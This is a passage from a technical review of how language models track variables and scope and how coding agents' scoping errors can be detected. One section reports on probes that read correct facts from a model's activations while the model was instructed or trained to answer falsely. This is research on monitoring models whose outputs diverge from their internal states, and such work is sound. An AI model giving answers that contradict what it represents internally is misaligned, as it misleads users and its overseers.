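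To test where the updated contents might be, the researchers copied a vector from one text to another, either at the full stop after the swap sentence or at the colon where the model answers. If the model had rewritten its record at the swap, the full stop might have carried the new contents of all three boxes. Copying the vector there had only a limited effect, on the answer about one box, while copying the vector at the colon affected the answers about all three. The strong effect at the colon proves little by itself, since in late layers that vector contains the answer. The weak effect at the full stop is better evidence against a rewrite at the swap, though an updated record could also be spread over several tokens. Information about the sock also went to the answer directly from the place where the text first mentions it, without passing through the box labels.

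Oh and Demberg then searched for the heads responsible and switched off the rest. Accuracy is how often the right object scored highest among the three, so guessing gives about 0.33.

| Model | Whole model | Circuit alone | Random heads | Heads in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 38 of 672 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 83 of 768 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 42 of 672 |
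| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 40 of 1,024 |

One group of heads in Gemma 2 9B acts as the pointer. When the researchers made these heads attend to the first pair instead of the second and changed nothing else, the score for "rabbit" rose by 6.79. In a control, where the other text had different objects in the same arrangement, the change was 0.26. Shifting the tag that these heads search for made them attend mainly to the other pair in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random shift. Also shifting the tags on the original pair to match reduced the figure to 12%. The same tests gave weaker results in Gemma 3 12B, and in the Llama models the outcome depended mostly on the tags stored with the boxes and objects.

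Most of these texts contain a single swap. The pattern held when Oh and Demberg added more boxes and a second swap as a distraction. But a long series of swaps that affect one another would require the model to apply many rules in the right order, and the experiments don't show how it would do that.

### Networks that combine changes layer by layer

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained or fine-tuned language models to predict where each of a fixed set of objects ends up after a sequence of rearrangements, such as swaps. The models learned one of two ways to build up the result over successive layers.

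The first relies on the fact that one can combine rearrangements in groups. Take this program:

```python
a, b, c = 1, 2, 3
a, b = b, a
b, c = c, b
a, b = b, a
b, c = c, b
```

Working through the four swaps line by line takes four steps and ends with `a = 3`, `b = 1` and `c = 2`. The first two swaps together rotate the values, so that `a` takes the value of `b`, `b` takes that of `c`, and `c` takes that of `a`. The last two swaps do the same. One layer can work out the combined effect of each pair at the same time, and the next layer can combine the two results. Four swaps therefore need two layers, eight need three, and 1,000 need about ten.

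In the second way, the model first determines whether the number of swaps is even or odd. This rules out half the possible results, because every swap turns an "even" arrangement into an "odd" one or the reverse. After four swaps, for example, the values above can only be in the order 1, 2, 3; 2, 3, 1; or 3, 1, 2. The model then uses the grouping method to choose among the remaining orders.

Tang and colleagues found no such build-up across layers. They suspect the difference comes from the wording of the box task, whose operations name the objects. A model can answer a question about Box 1 by collecting every sentence that mentions Box 1 and finding the objects named there. A rearrangement doesn't specify which objects it moves, so a model can't interpret it without knowing what came before. Training probably matters too, because Li, Guo and Andreas trained their networks on a task that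 can't be solved by collecting mentions, while Tang and colleagues used pretrained models without further training.

One operation in Kim and Schuster's original study, which moves "the contents of" one box to another without listing them, could help separate these explanations. GPT-3.5 could track these moves to some extent, but its accuracy fell quickly towards the random baseline as the number of operations grew. If pretrained models showed earlier states in earlier layers on this version of the task, the wording would be the likely reason for Tang and colleagues' result. If they failed the task, training would seem more important.

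### Four kinds of assignment

How hard it is to follow a variable depends on the kind of assignment. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems into four levels and illustrates each with variables:

| Level | Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The variable gets one value and keeps it | `let x = 4` |
| 2 | The variable gets a new value stated in the code | `x = 2` |
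| 3 | The new value depends on the old one | `x = x + 5` |
| 4 | The new value comes from another variable, as in a swap | `x, y = y, x` |

The mathematical line between the second and third levels depends on repetition. Let $w$ be any sequence of changes, and $w^n$ the same sequence carried out $n$ times. In a problem of the first or second level, there is always some $n$ for which

$$w^n = w^{n+1},$$

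so one more repetition makes no difference. Setting `x` to 2 twice is the same as doing it once. At the third level, the benchmark's numbers wrap around after a maximum, so repeated additions go round in a circle and never settle. Repeated swaps don't settle either. The fourth level is the hardest because its problems don't always break down into replaceable values and counters that wrap around.

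The benchmark, StateBench, contains problems with 8 to 64,000 assignments. It tested four models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well on the first two levels, but their accuracy on the third and fourth fell to chance as inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Current models therefore have little trouble with ordinary reassignment, even in long texts, but still struggle with long series of dependent updates.

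Real code contains both kinds of problem. The paper took functions from CRUXEval and counted the steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final output. Many functions had a very low count, and many others had a very high one, as is typical of the harder levels.

StateBench presents every problem in six formats. One looks like code, with lines such as `a <- 38;`, while the others describe spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, people changing rooms, coloured lights or numbers hidden in a long text, as in the RULER benchmark. Pretrained models without further tuning did much better with the RULER format than with spreadsheet cells. On the same first-level problems, small models were nearly perfect in the RULER format but close to guessing in the spreadsheet format. The paper's discussion focuses on that contrast and draws no separate conclusion about code. Such a large difference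 between two kinds of English is a reason to be careful about applying results from boxes to programs.

### What happens when an inner scope ends

None of these tasks has scopes, but retrieval on demand makes a prediction about them, which the studies above leave untested. Consider a JavaScript program with two inner blocks:

```js
var x = 1;
{
  let x = 2;
}
{
  let x = 3;
}
var y = x;
```

`y` is 1. An interpreter keeps a running state and, at each closing brace, discards the inner `x`, which makes the outer one visible again. If a language model works as Tang and colleagues and Oh and Demberg describe, it keeps the pairs `x`–1, `x`–2 and `x`–3 where it first recorded them, even after the braces close. The inner declarations never overwrote the outer value, so the model doesn't need to restore it. But when the model reaches the `x` in the last line, it has three values to choose from.

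In the box task, the text helps with that choice because every "remove" and "move" names the object it affects, whereas a closing brace doesn't name the variables whose scope it ends. In Python, the end of a function is even less explicit, marked only by a change of indentation. The vectors at `let x = 3` can't record that the scope has ended, because the brace comes later. The model has to determine at the brace or afterwards that the inner values no longer apply, and later mentions of `x` don't indicate this. If it fails, the most likely wrong answer is 3, the most recent value.

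Researchers could test the first part of this prediction by adding several lines that don't mention `x` after the last block and training probes to read the value of the visible `x`. If the model keeps a running state, the probes should find the 1 soon after the brace. If it retrieves the value on demand, they should do poorly until the model reaches the `x` in the last line. The numbers and the order of definitions would need to vary across programs so that a probe can't succeed by always choosing the first value.

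Accuracy alone could also provide evidence. Suppose the two blocks declare `p` and `q` instead of `x`. The program still opens and closes two scopes, so a model with a running state has about as much to track as before. But a model that searches for the value of `x` when it needs it now finds only one candidate. If models retrieve values on demand, then extra blocks should hurt accuracy much more when they reuse the name `x` than when they don't.

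The remove tag suggests a different mistake, in which the outer variable disappears along with the inner one:

```python
x = 1

def f():
    x = 2
    del x

f()
y = x
```

The `del` statement deletes only the local `x`, so `y` is 1. A model that marks the name `x` as gone everywhere, as CodeLlama-13B often did with the pill, would predict an error on the last line. Renaming the local variable to `z` would be a control. The parallel with the box task is imperfect because the tag there suppresses the answer itself, while here it would have to suppress a name that leads to the answer.

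Scope adds little difficulty in terms of the four levels. If nesting depth is limited and every assigned value is written explicitly, the problem belongs to the second level, because when a block declares its own `x`, running the block twice leaves the outer `x` the same as running it once. Current models handle that level well in long texts, so they may well handle these short programs too. Failures would be more likely in smaller models, or where many definitions share a name. The test should also require an immediate answer, because a model that writes out its steps can track the state in its own text.

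## Scoping errors in code that models write and edit

When a language model writes or edits code, it can mistake what a name refers to. Some of these mistakes stop the program or keep it from compiling, while others give a wrong result with no error message. Most published frequencies cover mistakes that produce an error message, because those are the easiest to count.

### Errors that stop the program

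An undefined name is one with no definition that the use can reach. It can appear when a model moves code into a new function:

```python
def report(prices):
    rate = 0.2
    return add_tax(prices)

def add_tax(prices):
    return [p + p * rate for p in prices]
```

`rate` is local to `report`, so `report([10])` raises a `NameError`. Python looks for the name only when that part of the code runs, so `report([])` returns an empty list, and a test that used an empty list would pass. A Java, C or Rust compiler would reject the equivalent program before it ran.

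A duplicate declaration introduces the same name twice in one scope:

```js
let total = 0;
let total = 10;
```

JavaScript will not run any of this program. With `var` instead of `let`, the second line would reassign `total`. In Python, a second assignment is also a reassignment, and a second function with the same name replaces the first without an error.

### Errors that run silently

Capture can happen when an edit adds a parameter. The function below returns the first five items of a list and whether the whole list exceeds a storage limit:

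```python
limit = 100

def show(items):
    return items[:5], len(items) > limit
```

Suppose a model turns the 5 into a parameter and names it `limit`:

```python
def show(items, limit):
    return items[:limit], len(items) > limit
```

For a list of ten items, the second result used to be `False`. Now `show(items, 5)` gives `True`, because both uses of `limit` refer to the parameter.

Accidental overwriting needs only one variable. The edit reuses a name whose old value the program still needs:

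```python
def average(prices):
    n = len(prices)
    for n in prices:
        print(n)
    return sum(prices) / n
```

Without the loop, `average([2, 4, 6])` returns 4. With it, the function returns 2, because `n` is 6 when the loop ends.

A model can also write the name of the wrong variable:

```python
def area(width, height):
    return width * width
```

Here each name refers to exactly one variable, and the model has used the wrong one. A test with a square would pass despite the mistake. Of these silent errors, only capture involves two variables with the same name.

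### Undeclared variables in generated programs

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, studied 86,726 generated programs that failed to compile or crashed. Seven models had written solutions to 1,651 programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. GPT-4.1-mini classified the errors, and its labels for compilation errors exactly matched those of human annotators in 84–91% of a test sample, depending on the language. These are the results for a basic prompt:

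| Language | Undeclared variables | All compilation errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 410 | 6,706 | 6.1% |
| C | 713 | 6,850 | 10.4% |
| Java | 566 | 3,611 | 15.7% |
| Rust | 490 | 12,942 | 3.8% |

The shares differ much more across languages than the counts do, because a share depends heavily on what other errors the programs contain. Rust's share is low because its programs contained thousands of type errors, while Java's is high partly because its programs rarely lacked an import.

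Undeclared variables were also rare as a share of all programs. Six of the models wrote 49,530 C++ programs with this prompt, and at most 409 of them (0.8%) had this error. The seventh and most recent model, gpt-oss-120b, made the error once in C++, while Qwen2.5 14B made it 160 times. All seven models are old by late 2026 standards, so the error is probably even rarer in code from current models.

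Asking for step-by-step reasoning left the number of undeclared variables in C++ at about 400, although missing imports fell by more than a third. Feedback from the compiler and tests helped more. With it, the models removed the undeclared variable in 76% of cases, but the program then passed all its tests in only 5.3%. For missing imports, the rate of passing all tests was 12.4%. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that adding an import is a local fix, while repairing a variable requires working out how the rest of the program uses it.

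Another possible reason is that undeclared variables made up a larger share of errors on harder problems, where a program is more likely to have other faults too. A model can also get rid of the compiler error by substituting any variable of a suitable type, which leaves a mistake the compiler doesn't report. The study can't show how often this happened, because it excluded programs that ran but gave wrong output. Redefinition is one of the study's error categories, but its tables omit it because it never exceeded 3% in any column.

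### Names missing from the prompt

Editing existing code adds a difficulty, because a name may be defined outside the code the model is given. In *Refactoring with LLMs*, Chen Kuang Piao, Paul and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 to refactor Java code (restructure it without changing what it does). They used 53 real cases from ANTLR4 and JUnit, tried several styles of prompt, and ran each prompt five times.

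Each of the five runs made about 180 attempts on ANTLR4. In 49 to 56 of these, the new code had valid syntax but failed to compile. The table gives the number of compiler messages per run, as a range.

| Message | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown variable | 48–76 | 41–57 |
| Unknown method | 13–31 | 29–33 |
| Name already defined | 26–29 | 27–34 |
| All messages | 134–174 | 123–158 |

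Unknown variables accounted for between a third and 44% of the messages in each run. The share of failed attempts with an unknown variable may differ, because each failed attempt produced two or three messages on average and one missing declaration can cause a message at every use. On JUnit, each run of 30 attempts produced only two to four messages, all about unknown methods.

Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues blame most of these errors on missing context, since the prompt contained the code to refactor but not the rest of the project. In one case, GPT-4o-mini wrote a method that used `data` and `offset` without declaring either. Some of the duplicates have a similar explanation. A script inserted the model's new methods into the original class, and a model can't check which names are taken if the class isn't in its prompt. The researchers suggest that the script could check for existing methods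 and rename the new ones.

So these counts mostly reflect how often a model guesses wrongly about code it hasn't seen. The Split Variable refactoring is closer to a test of binding. It replaces a variable that serves two purposes with a separate variable for each, so the model must work out which assignment each use reads. GPT-4o-mini's versions compiled 97% of the time and DeepSeek-V3's always did, with no new test failures. However, the reported averages and spreads suggest there were only two such cases.

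### Early categories and the VarMisuse task

Older work distinguished names that don't exist from names that exist but are wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, examined 557 incorrect solutions that six models wrote for 164 short Python problems. Their categories include "undefined name" and "wrong method/variable". Most programs with an undefined name crashed and failed every test. The paper's example of a wrong method or variable calls `str` on a number where the program needs `bin`, which converts it to binary, so the category covers wrong functions as well as wrong variables.

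*Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi, 2017) introduced VarMisuse, the task that began the practice of testing whether a model can choose the right variable in scope. The task removes one use of a variable from a C# file, and the model must pick the variable that belongs there. The candidates are all the variables in scope that have a suitable type, so the compiler would accept any of them.

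The trained model also found real bugs. In RavenDB, an open-source database, a test fetched one object into `clazz` and checked that it existed, then fetched another into `first` but checked `clazz` again instead of `first`. The developers fixed the mistake after Allamanis and colleagues reported it.

Their best model chose the right variable 85.5% of the time, but it didn't have to resolve any names because compiler tools had already linked each use of a variable to the places where the program last read or wrote it. The model was a small network that read programs as graphs containing these links. For each candidate variable, the researchers added the links it would have in the gap. The model then had to judge which variable suited the purpose, for example whether the code needed a counter or a filename.

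*Learning Graph Structure With A Finite-State Automaton Layer* (2020) uses a later form of the task, in which half of the Python samples contain a bug made by replacing an identifier with a different one from the same program. The model has to find the wrong identifier and point to a place where the right one occurs. Because the two identifiers always differ, the task still doesn't test whether a model can choose between two variables with the same name. A version that tests scope could plant captures instead, as in the edited `show` function, where `limit` is the right name but refers to the wrong variable.

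### A variable named `omega`

Wu, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Automated Code Development for PDE Solvers Using Large Language Models*, describe an error that may have involved scope. They used o1-preview, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extend XLB, a Python library that simulates fluids. The models' code sometimes used the library's `omega` parameter before defining it or gave it a value of the wrong type.

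Explicit instructions such as "The variable omega must be provided" didn't help. The errors stopped when the researchers renamed the variable to `freq_val`. Missing context is a less likely cause here than in the Java study, because the models that wrote and debugged the code had the whole library in their prompts.

Wu, Zhang and Zhu offer two explanations. The models may have made a scoping error, mistaking the local variable `omega` for a global one because it occurs so often in XLB. Or they may have learned a habit from public code, where programs often have no explicit `omega` variable. A program can receive the value as an argument under another name, for example, or write out the formula wherever it needs the value.

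Whether the successful renaming favours either explanation depends on where the researchers renamed `omega`. If they renamed it only in the new code, both explanations predict that the error would stop, because `freq_val` would be rare in both the library and public code. If they renamed it throughout XLB, `freq_val` would be as common there as `omega` had been. The library's usage should then have led the models to treat `freq_val` as a global variable too, so the fix would point to a habit from training instead. Trying both renamings would help to distinguish the explanations.

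In the same project, the models also kept importing a class named `PeriodicBC`, which XLB doesn't have, even after they were told not to. The researchers suspect that the name is common in other simulation libraries. They solved the problem by adding an empty class with that name.

### Finding the cause of an error

These cases suggest a way to investigate a scoping error. Change one thing in the prompt at a time, have the model write the code again many times, and see whether the error becomes less common. Suppose a model confuses a function's own `rate` with a module-level `rate`:

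| Change to the prompt | Likely cause if the error becomes rarer |
|---|---|
| Add a definition that was missing | Missing context |
| Remove unrelated code between the definition and the use | Difficulty retrieving distant information |
| Rename both variables to `v1` | Associations with the word `rate` |
| Rename only the module-level variable to `v1` | Difficulty telling apart variables with the same name |

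The last two changes are best used together, because renaming a single variable, as in the `omega` case, can remove both a familiar word and a clash with another variable. Renaming both variables to `v1` removes the familiar word but keeps the clash. If that makes no difference but giving them separate names helps, the shared name is probably the problem, and this result is the strongest sign of a failure to follow scope.

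A control is also necessary because some models react to almost any change in a prompt, as GPT-5.2 did in tests by Spiess and colleagues. Renaming a variable unrelated to the error would show how much difference an irrelevant edit makes.

Most published counts can't separate these causes, because they record what went wrong in the finished program. Take this C code:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
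    sum += i;
}
printf("%d", i);
```

The compiler reports `i` in the last line as undeclared, because `i` exists only inside the loop. If `sum` were misspelled as `smu` in that line instead, the compiler would report the same kind of error. Both mistakes would count as an "undeclared variable", but only the first involves scope. Python allows `i` to be used after the loop, so the same habit would cause no error there.

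Studies of how models trace code have a similar gap. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, had four reasoning models predict the output of 427 Python programs. They sorted the mistakes in the models' written reasoning into nine categories, such as computation, indexing and control flow, but none for scope. About half of the 1,424 failures on valid inputs began at a basic statement, such as an assignment or arithmetic. If a model read the wrong `x` at such a statement, its mistake would have to go into a category meant for something else. The study may also lack a scope category because its programs averaged only 8 to 12 lines and so had little room for nested scopes.

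### Errors that remain after an agent's own tests

Coding agents can run programs and read error messages, so they should catch many undefined names themselves. Data from 2026 on the errors they leave behind rarely separates scoping errors from other errors. Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026), in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, examined 438 sets of proposed changes by five agents, most of them by OpenAI Codex. Pylint, a program that checks Python code for problems, found more problems after the changes than before in 611 of 2,528 files (24.17%).

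Most of the new problems were stylistic, such as long lines. Pylint can also detect undefined names, but Almukhtar and colleagues classified each file by the net change in its number of problems. An edit that introduced an undefined name and shortened two long lines would therefore count as an improvement. Developers accepted 322 of the 438 proposals, including 129 that introduced new problems.

Passing an agent's own tests is weak evidence that its code is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark where agents develop a program's features in stages, 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing also passed hidden tests. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, the success rate was 52.9% when the agent's final test had passed and 47.9% when it had failed. Agents also failed to notice earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. These figures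 cover all kinds of errors, and a non-exhaustive search found no separate count of the scoping errors that remain.

The way agents write tests suggests that they could easily miss silent scoping errors. In an example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), GPT-5.4's tests for a function that processes e-mail would still pass if the whole function were replaced by `return 0`. Agents in this benchmark rarely tested what should stay unchanged, which is what capture and overwriting affect. A test for the edited `show` function might check that `show(items, 5)` returns five items, but it would catch the capture only if it also checked the second result, which the edit was not meant to change.

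## Checking a coding agent's changes for wrong references

A reviewer can find many wrong references with ordinary program analysis, before anyone has to judge the code. These checks start with the cheapest and leave the question of intent until last:

1. Compile the changed code or run a linter, a program that looks for problems without running the code.
2. Find the variable that each name refers to before and after the edit. List the existing uses that now refer to a different variable, or to none.
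3. Find the assignments that can reach each use before and after the edit. List the uses where these differ.
4. Run tests that exercise the listed uses.
5. Ask a person or a model whether the remaining differences are what the edit was supposed to do.

### A loop that overwrites a parameter

This Python function writes some rows to a file:

```python
def save(rows, path):
    write(rows, path)
```

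Suppose a developer asks an agent to also write copies to the files in a module-level list, `extra_paths`. The agent adds a loop:

```python
def save(rows, path):
    for path in extra_paths:
        write(rows, path)
    write(rows, path)
```

Python runs this without an error or warning. Pylint warns that the loop reuses the name of a parameter, but it gives the same warning when the reuse is harmless because nothing reads the parameter after the loop. Pylint would not give this warning if `path` were an ordinary local variable.

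Resolving the names reveals no change, because the `path` in the last line refers to the function's parameter in both versions. The loop assigns to that parameter instead of creating its own variable.

Reaching definitions reveal the fault. Before the edit, only the value from the caller could reach the last line, but now the loop's assignment can too.

The reviewer can also use this to choose a test. If `extra_paths` is empty, the test passes because the loop never assigns anything. If the list contains `a.csv` and `b.csv`, `save(rows, "main.csv")` writes `a.csv` once and `b.csv` twice, and never writes `main.csv`. The test should start in an empty folder, because a `main.csv` left over from an earlier run could hide the mistake.

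The last check is necessary because a new reaching definition can be intentional. For example, adding `path = path.strip()` above the original `write` would also produce one. Here the developer asked for extra copies, so the code should clearly still write the main file.

The fix is to use another name, such as `extra_path`, for the two occurrences in the loop. Python has only one variable here, so an automatic rename would also change the parameter and the occurrence in the last line, and the fault would remain.

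The same edit would be harmless in JavaScript if the loop declared its own variable:

```js
function save(rows, path) {
  for (const path of extraPaths) {
    write(rows, path);
  }
  write(rows, path);
}
```

The last line still writes to the caller's path. With `var` instead of `const`, the loop would overwrite the parameter as in Python.

### Why both comparisons are useful

The table applies the second and third checks to this edit and to the earlier examples of scoping errors.

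| Mistake | Variable changed | Reaching definitions changed |
|---|---|---|
| `rate` is missing from a new function | yes, now none | yes, now none |
| `limit` becomes a parameter of `show` | yes | yes |
| A loop reuses `n` in `average` | no | yes |
| A loop reuses `path` in `save` | no | yes |
| New function `area` returns `width * width` | no earlier version | no earlier version |

In these examples, comparing reaching definitions catches everything that comparing name resolution does. But intended edits often change reaching definitions and rarely make an existing use refer to a different variable, so comparing name resolution gives a shorter list of changes that deserve more suspicion. Neither comparison helps with `area`, because someone has to know what the function should calculate. Both can also miss names that a program looks up as text while it runs.

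### Letting the editor carry out renames

For renaming, a model can choose the names and leave the editing to an integrated development environment (IDE), a code editor with built-in program analysis. Bellur, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring*, describe a system of this kind from January 2026, CoRenameAgent. It handles renames that belong together:

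1. A developer renames one item, for example from `JoinHint` to `QueryHint`. An agent turns this into a general rule, "change Join to Query".
2. A second agent proposes matching renames in the same file, and the developer accepts or rejects each one. After a rejection, the first agent adds an exception to the rule, such as leaving public methods alone.
3. The IDE carries out the accepted renames. Its checks block a rename that would cause shadowing or change which method a call runs, and the agent receives an error message.
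4. A third agent looks for related files by following dependencies and searching for keywords, and the second agent continues there.

The agents can replace text in comments but never edit the code directly. In the `JoinHint` example from the Apache Flink project, the developers had renamed 24 items across 39 files, and CoRenameAgent found 19 of those items.

Bellur and colleagues tested it on two sets of renames from Java projects. These results are for the newer set, which contains 1,573 renames made after May 2025. Precision is the share of proposed renames that the developers had made, and recall is the share of the developers' renames that the system found.

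| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini alone | 46% | 17% | 25% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 73% | 41% |
| CoRenameAgent with o4-mini | 45% | 53% | 48.5% |

On the older set, CoRenameAgent's F1 was 54.6% and Codex's was 50%. CoRenameAgent had an advantage, because a simulated developer with access to the right answers accepted or rejected its proposals, while Codex got no feedback. On part of the newer set, CoRenameAgent's precision was 11% without feedback, 20% with feedback, and 47% when it also used the feedback to refine its rule.

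These scores measure which names a system chose, not whether its edits broke the program. Bellur and colleagues report that CoRenameAgent's renames caused no compilation or semantic errors. When GPT-4o-mini edited the code directly, 45% to 92% of the files it changed failed to compile, depending on the project. In a separate one-week study, 20 graduate students accepted 91% of CoRenameAgent's suggestions.

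The safety of this approach depends on the IDE, and IDEs can introduce bugs too. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026) collected 226 bugs that automatic refactoring had introduced in Java code. Of these, 64 came from IntelliJ IDEA, which CoRenameAgent uses, though IntelliJ's developers may since have fixed some of the causes. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Small Language Models in Detecting Refactoring Bugs* (2025) gives a Python example in which the refactoring library Rope renamed a variable to `continue`, a reserved word. A reviewer should therefore run the first four checks on automatic renames too.

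### How well models review refactorings

Gheyi and colleagues used their 226 bugs to test models as reviewers. They gave each model a short program before and after the refactoring and asked whether the new version compiled and behaved the same. If the model reported a change in behaviour, it also had to write a test that gave different results on the two versions.

One of the bugs involves a wrong reference. A method `m` in class `B` calls `super.k()`, which runs the `k` of `B`'s parent class and returns 10. Eclipse moved `m` into a subclass of `B`. There, `super` refers to `B`, which has its own `k`, so the call returns 20. GPT-5.4 and the small open model GPT-OSS-20B both found this bug in all five runs.

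In the first run, GPT-5.4 answered correctly for 93.8% of the bugs and GPT-OSS-20B for 80.5%. But 185 of the 226 programs failed to compile, so always answering "compilation error" would have scored 81.9%. A compiler finds such errors anyway.

The 41 changes in behaviour are a better test. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 identified 88–93% of them per run. GPT-OSS-20B identified 85–93%. GPT-5.4's most persistent failures involved names. It classified one faulty method rename as preserving the program's behaviour in all five runs, and missed a faulty field rename in four. The programs had at most 28 lines before refactoring. Every refactoring was faulty, so the study doesn't show how often these models would flag correct refactorings as faulty.

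Names that mislead the model writing the code can also mislead a model reviewing it. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) asked an agent based on Gemini whether two pieces of C++ code were equivalent. One checked `has_value()` and the other `IsEmpty()`. The agent assumed from the names that these functions were opposites and wrongly answered yes. It still reasoned incorrectly after seeing the functions' definitions.

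*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found a related bias in models that grade code in five languages. The models were typically more likely to accept code with longer variable names or comments saying it was correct. Larger models were not reliably more resistant to this bias.

One remedy is to check the reviewing agent's reasoning with program analysis. Sistla and colleagues had a model translate the agent's explanation into formal statements, then used a logic program to test whether those statements supported the agent's conclusion. The method validated the agent's reasoning for 13 of 20 errors in which a program read a variable before giving it a value, a reaching-definitions problem. In a separate test on equivalent programs, it caught six of the agent's eight wrong verdicts. However, it did not check the statements against the code, so a consistent explanation based on a false claim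 about the program could still pass.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a different approach, EVIDENT, in which a model gathers the information needed to assess a possible bug and a program analysis tool determines whether the bug is real. For `save`, a model could similarly help find the relevant code, and an analyser could determine which assignments reach the last line.

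### Repeating a review with neutral names

To find out whether names are misleading a reviewer, one can replace them with placeholders and repeat the review. `save` would become:

```python
def f0(v0, v1):
    for v1 in v2:
        write(v0, v1)
    write(v0, v1)
```

`write` keeps its name because it is defined elsewhere. The version before the edit needs the same replacements. Shen and colleagues confirmed that their renaming left the programs' syntax trees identical apart from the names.

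If a model misses the overwritten parameter in the original but finds it in this version, the word `path` may have led it to assume that the last line writes to the main file. The reviewer should test the model on both versions several times, because models' verdicts vary. Over five runs on the same 226 bugs, GPT-OSS-20B got 36% of them right in some runs and wrong in others.

When a name is shadowed, as `limit` is in `show`, giving each variable its own placeholder makes a capture easy to see. But it also resolves the name for the model, so a test of the model should use the same placeholder for both variables.

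Neutral names are also better for asking which assignment reaches a line than for asking whether an edit does what the developer wanted.

Gheyi and colleagues tested how stable the models' verdicts were by adding unused variables, comments and other inert code to the programs. GPT-5.4's accuracy hardly changed. They did not rename anything already in the programs, so this test does not show how much the models relied on names.

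### Detecting variables that are out of scope

Albuquerque, Gheyi and Ribeiro (2024), in *Evaluating the Capability of LLMs in Identifying Compilation Errors in Configurable Systems*, asked ChatGPT4 in April 2024 whether short programs would compile. The model recognised the error in 7 of 10 programs that used a variable outside its scope. Two of the three misses involved a C++ loop variable used after its loop.

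Newer results for related errors are much better. Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Foundation Models for Variability-Induced Compilation Errors*, tested GPT-OSS-20B on C programs with parts that can be switched on or off when the program is compiled. This simplified example fails if `B` is on and `A` is off:

```c
#if defined(A)
int total = 0;
#endif
#if defined(B)
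int *p = &total;
#endif
```

The model flagged 99.7% of 1,071 programs where the first compiler error concerned an identifier or its binding. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of programs that compiled without any message, but 70% (217 of 309) of programs that produced a harmless warning.

A model generated these programs from a few examples. None is longer than 25 lines, and many share the same structure. They mostly test whether a declaration is present under a given combination of settings. The result therefore doesn't directly update the 2024 figure, which involved ordinary scopes such as loops.

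The study also tested Codex with GPT-5.5 on 100 files from five real projects, including OpenSSL and Vim. Codex found the intended fault in 94 of them. The researchers had planted 95 of the faults, and the faults were not limited to names. Every file contained a fault, so the rate of false alarms is again unknown. For ordinary code, a compiler is still the better way to find an undeclared variable. A model is more useful when the code has too many combinations of settings to compile them all.

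### Decoding what a model has bound together

The checks so far examine the code. Researchers have also looked for evidence of mistakes in models' activations.

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) builds on the binding IDs that link names to their attributes. Its probes take short texts about two people and produce a list of facts, such as "Greg lives in Peru". The paper uses Tulu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2.

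First, four linear probes look for names, countries, jobs and foods at each token. The method then matches each country, job or food with the name whose vector is most similar to its own, comparing only the directions that carry binding information. For vectors $z_s$ and $z_t$, the similarity is

$$d(s,t) = z_s^\top U S^2 U^\top z_t,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the chosen directions and $S$ gives each one a weight.

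To find these directions, Feng and colleagues moved the binding IDs of two pairs to their midpoint, so the model could match names to countries only by chance. They then measured which joint changes to the vectors at a name and a country restored the right answer. Fifty of the 5,120 directions were enough to swap pairs.

They trained the probes on simple templates and tested them on stories and Spanish translations too. They also put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" in front of the texts. Each score below is the number of correctly decoded facts divided by the number of facts in either the correct list or the decoded one, so 1 is perfect.

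| Text | Model's answers | Probes | Model's answers, with instruction | Probes, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The instruction changed the model's answers but had almost no effect on the probes. In another test, the researchers trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. Its answers then scored 0, while the probes scored 0.68. The activations can therefore contain the right pairing even when the answer is wrong.

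The probes still make many mistakes. Each text contained six facts, and the probes got all six right in only 55% of the ordinary stories. In a test of gender stereotypes, they were biased, though less than the model's answers. This suggests that a model can also form the wrong pairing itself, and a probe that reads that pairing correctly would repeat the mistake.

Feng and colleagues did not test their method on code, and they warn that it may be too noisy for more than two entities. A function can easily have ten variables. The probes also choose from fixed lists of 14 to 60 words, while programmers often invent new identifiers. Most importantly, a probe for `save` would have to link the `path` in the last line to a particular assignment, rather than just to a filename, and update that link when the loop runs.

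### Predicting wrong lines from attribution graphs

In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a line of code is correct by examining the computation that produced it. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small model, on short programming tasks in Python, Java and C++.

He and colleagues built an attribution graph for each line. Some nodes represent features of the model's activations, and others represent the part of the computation that those features don't explain. Links show how strongly one node contributes to another. The researchers summarised each graph with measurements such as its size, how densely connected it was and how much influence came from the unexplained part. They then trained a classifier to predict from these measurements whether the line was wrong.

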